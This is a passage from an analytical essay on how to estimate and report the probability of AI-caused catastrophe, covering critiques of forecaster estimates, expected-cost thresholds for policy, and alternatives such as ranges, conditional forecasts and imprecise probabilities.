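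The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

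They also argue that a good forecasting record can't support a very low or fairly low estimate, because errors on rare events barely affect scores. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

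Those totals overstate the difficulty. The two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them on rare ones. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, one to two thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, and language models could answer that many. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object to track records because skill on other subjects may not carry over to AI catastrophe. That objection would still apply, and the evidence from the tournament supports it.

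They think pooling doesn't fix the estimates, because the forecasters may all be biased in the same direction. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes underestimating the probability of a rare event, so an unsure forecaster will report a figure near the top of the plausible range. This last point is weak, because someone torn equally between 0.1% and 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 5.05%, which is that person's overall probability.

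Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, saying that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That may be a sound rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high. Todd found that forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress, so they could just as easily share a bias toward underestimating the risk.

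Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They don't object to researchers or companies using these forecasts, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk.

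One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also check that their policies make sense if the risk is high. This reply succeeds against the claim about restrictions, but it doesn't weaken the case against treating a particular figure as established.

### Decisions without a stated probability

A common answer to this kind of scepticism is that a government can't avoid the question by declining to state a number, because its decisions imply one. A measure that reduces the risk is worth its cost, on expected harm alone, if the probability of catastrophe is above

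cost/(harm × share of the risk removed)

AIRO's questions about smaller harms imply a value of $2.2 million per death, which would value 800 million deaths at $1,760 trillion. If a measure removed a tenth of the risk and cost $100 billion, it would be worthwhile at any probability of those deaths above 0.06%. If it cost $20 trillion, the threshold would be 11%.

All three estimates in the worked example and every pooled figure support the cheaper measure. An official who rejected it would be treating the risk as below 0.06% or disputing another part of the calculation. For the expensive measure, the answer depends on how the estimates are pooled. The linear pool of three separate sources gives 9.3%, which is below the threshold, while grouping LEAP with AIRO gives 12%, which is above it.

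This reply shows that declining to give a number doesn't remove the judgement, but it doesn't make the judgement any more reliable. The implied figure is only a threshold, and it depends on a guess about how well the measure would work. Officials may also refuse a measure because it violates people's rights, whatever the expected harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that when the harm is this large, even a tiny probability seems to justify drastic action, and forecasters know least about tiny probabilities. An official could reasonably ask that a measure which passes at 0.06% also bring some benefit even if the catastrophe was never going to happen.

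A second defence of stated numbers is that other people can track and question them more easily than phrases. AIRO runs every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so readers can see when its estimates change and look for the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They take this as evidence that people read the same number in very different ways. But readers could notice the confusion only because she gave a number, which was about 40 times the superforecasters' median for extinction. Tracking numbers shows when people change their minds and where they disagree, but it can't show who is right about 2050.

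### Alternatives to a single number

Analysts can report the three estimates in several other ways, and each suits different decisions.

| What to report | Example | Decisions it can serve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled number | 6.4% or 9.3% | Ranking AI against other risks | Hides the disagreement and the choice of rule |
| A range | 2% to 20% | Checking whether a policy is worthwhile at both ends | The ends depend on whose estimates count |
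| Separate figures by method | LEAP 2%, AIRO 6%, threat model 20% | Choosing what to investigate next | Leaves the weighing to the reader |
| Conditional forecasts | LEAP: 1% with slow AI progress, 5% with rapid | Planning measures to start when a warning sign appears | Don't give the effect of changing the condition |
| A set of probabilities | Every value from 2% to 20% | Comparing options when nobody can defend the weights | Needs another rule when its members disagree |

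An official who has to divide a fixed budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs one risk figure for each, which makes a pooled number hard to avoid. The analyst should publish the pooling rule, the weights and the original estimates with it, so that others can redo the calculation.

A range is enough when a decision's threshold lies outside it. Every probability from 2% to 20% supports the $100 billion measure, so nobody needs to choose a single figure. The range doesn't settle the decision on the $20 trillion measure. Readers may also mistake it for a statistical confidence interval, when it is only the lowest and highest estimates someone chose to include. If the analyst included the estimates of all 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration, which used a different definition and date, the range would run from 0.0001% to 55% and wouldn't help with either measure.

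Separate figures are more useful to a research funder because they show where the disagreement lies. If the threat model gives 20% and the expert panel 2%, the funder can pay someone to find the step in the model that the panel would reject. Separate figures also let readers follow Ord's suggestion to work out the consequences under each estimate and average only at the end.

A government can use conditional forecasts to decide what to watch for. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A government could prepare safeguards in advance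 and require them once a model passed such a test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, also asked how safeguards would change the risk. That estimate is closer to what a policymaker needs than an overall probability is.

LEAP's conditional answers also indicate how much attention AI deserves relative to other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert attributed 67% of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because these figures are judgements about unprecedented events. Their advantage is that people will learn within a few years which condition came true. No one yet knows whether language models are as good at conditional questions as at ordinary ones, and Alexander puts this first among the open problems for AI forecasting.

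An analyst who can't defend any weights may prefer to use a set of probabilities, an approach that philosophers call imprecise probability. The analyst treats every value from 2% to 20% as permissible and compares the options under each. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a related method that separates evidence from ignorance. In Lohn's example, three faces of a die are visible and three are hidden. One visible face has a star and the other two are blank. Only one face is known to have a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who considered only the visible faces would estimate the probability at 1/3.

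For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the share for, and Plausibility is everything except the share against. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. The sceptics' initial 0.1% and the worried group's 25% could then both come from a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would assign 49.95% to evidence against and 50% to ignorance, while the worried group would assign 0.15% and 99.8%. In that case, the groups would disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe but not the evidence for it. Nobody asked the participants for these shares, and their written arguments suggest that they disagreed about the evidence on both sides.

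Lohn's two extra questions, how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, are easy to ask and could expose disagreements that a single probability would not show, but the answers are harder to combine. One standard method, Dempster's rule, gives a Belief of 26% and a Plausibility of 100% for the three estimates in the worked example, if each estimate is treated as a Belief and the remaining probability as ignorance. If the remainder is treated as evidence against a catastrophe, the rule amounts to a multiplicative pool with a prior of 50%, and Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03%, far below any of the three estimates. Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give conflicting results and produce paradoxes, and suggests a form of logarithmic pooling for experts who share evidence.

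A set of probabilities doesn't settle the hard decisions either. The $20 trillion measure is worth taking only if the probability is above 11%. An official who requires a measure to be worth taking at every probability in the set would reject it, because some are lower than that. One who judges each option by its worst expected outcome would adopt it, because at 20% it reduces expected harm by about $35 trillion. Even if the officials agreed on the set, they would still have to argue about how cautious a government should be.
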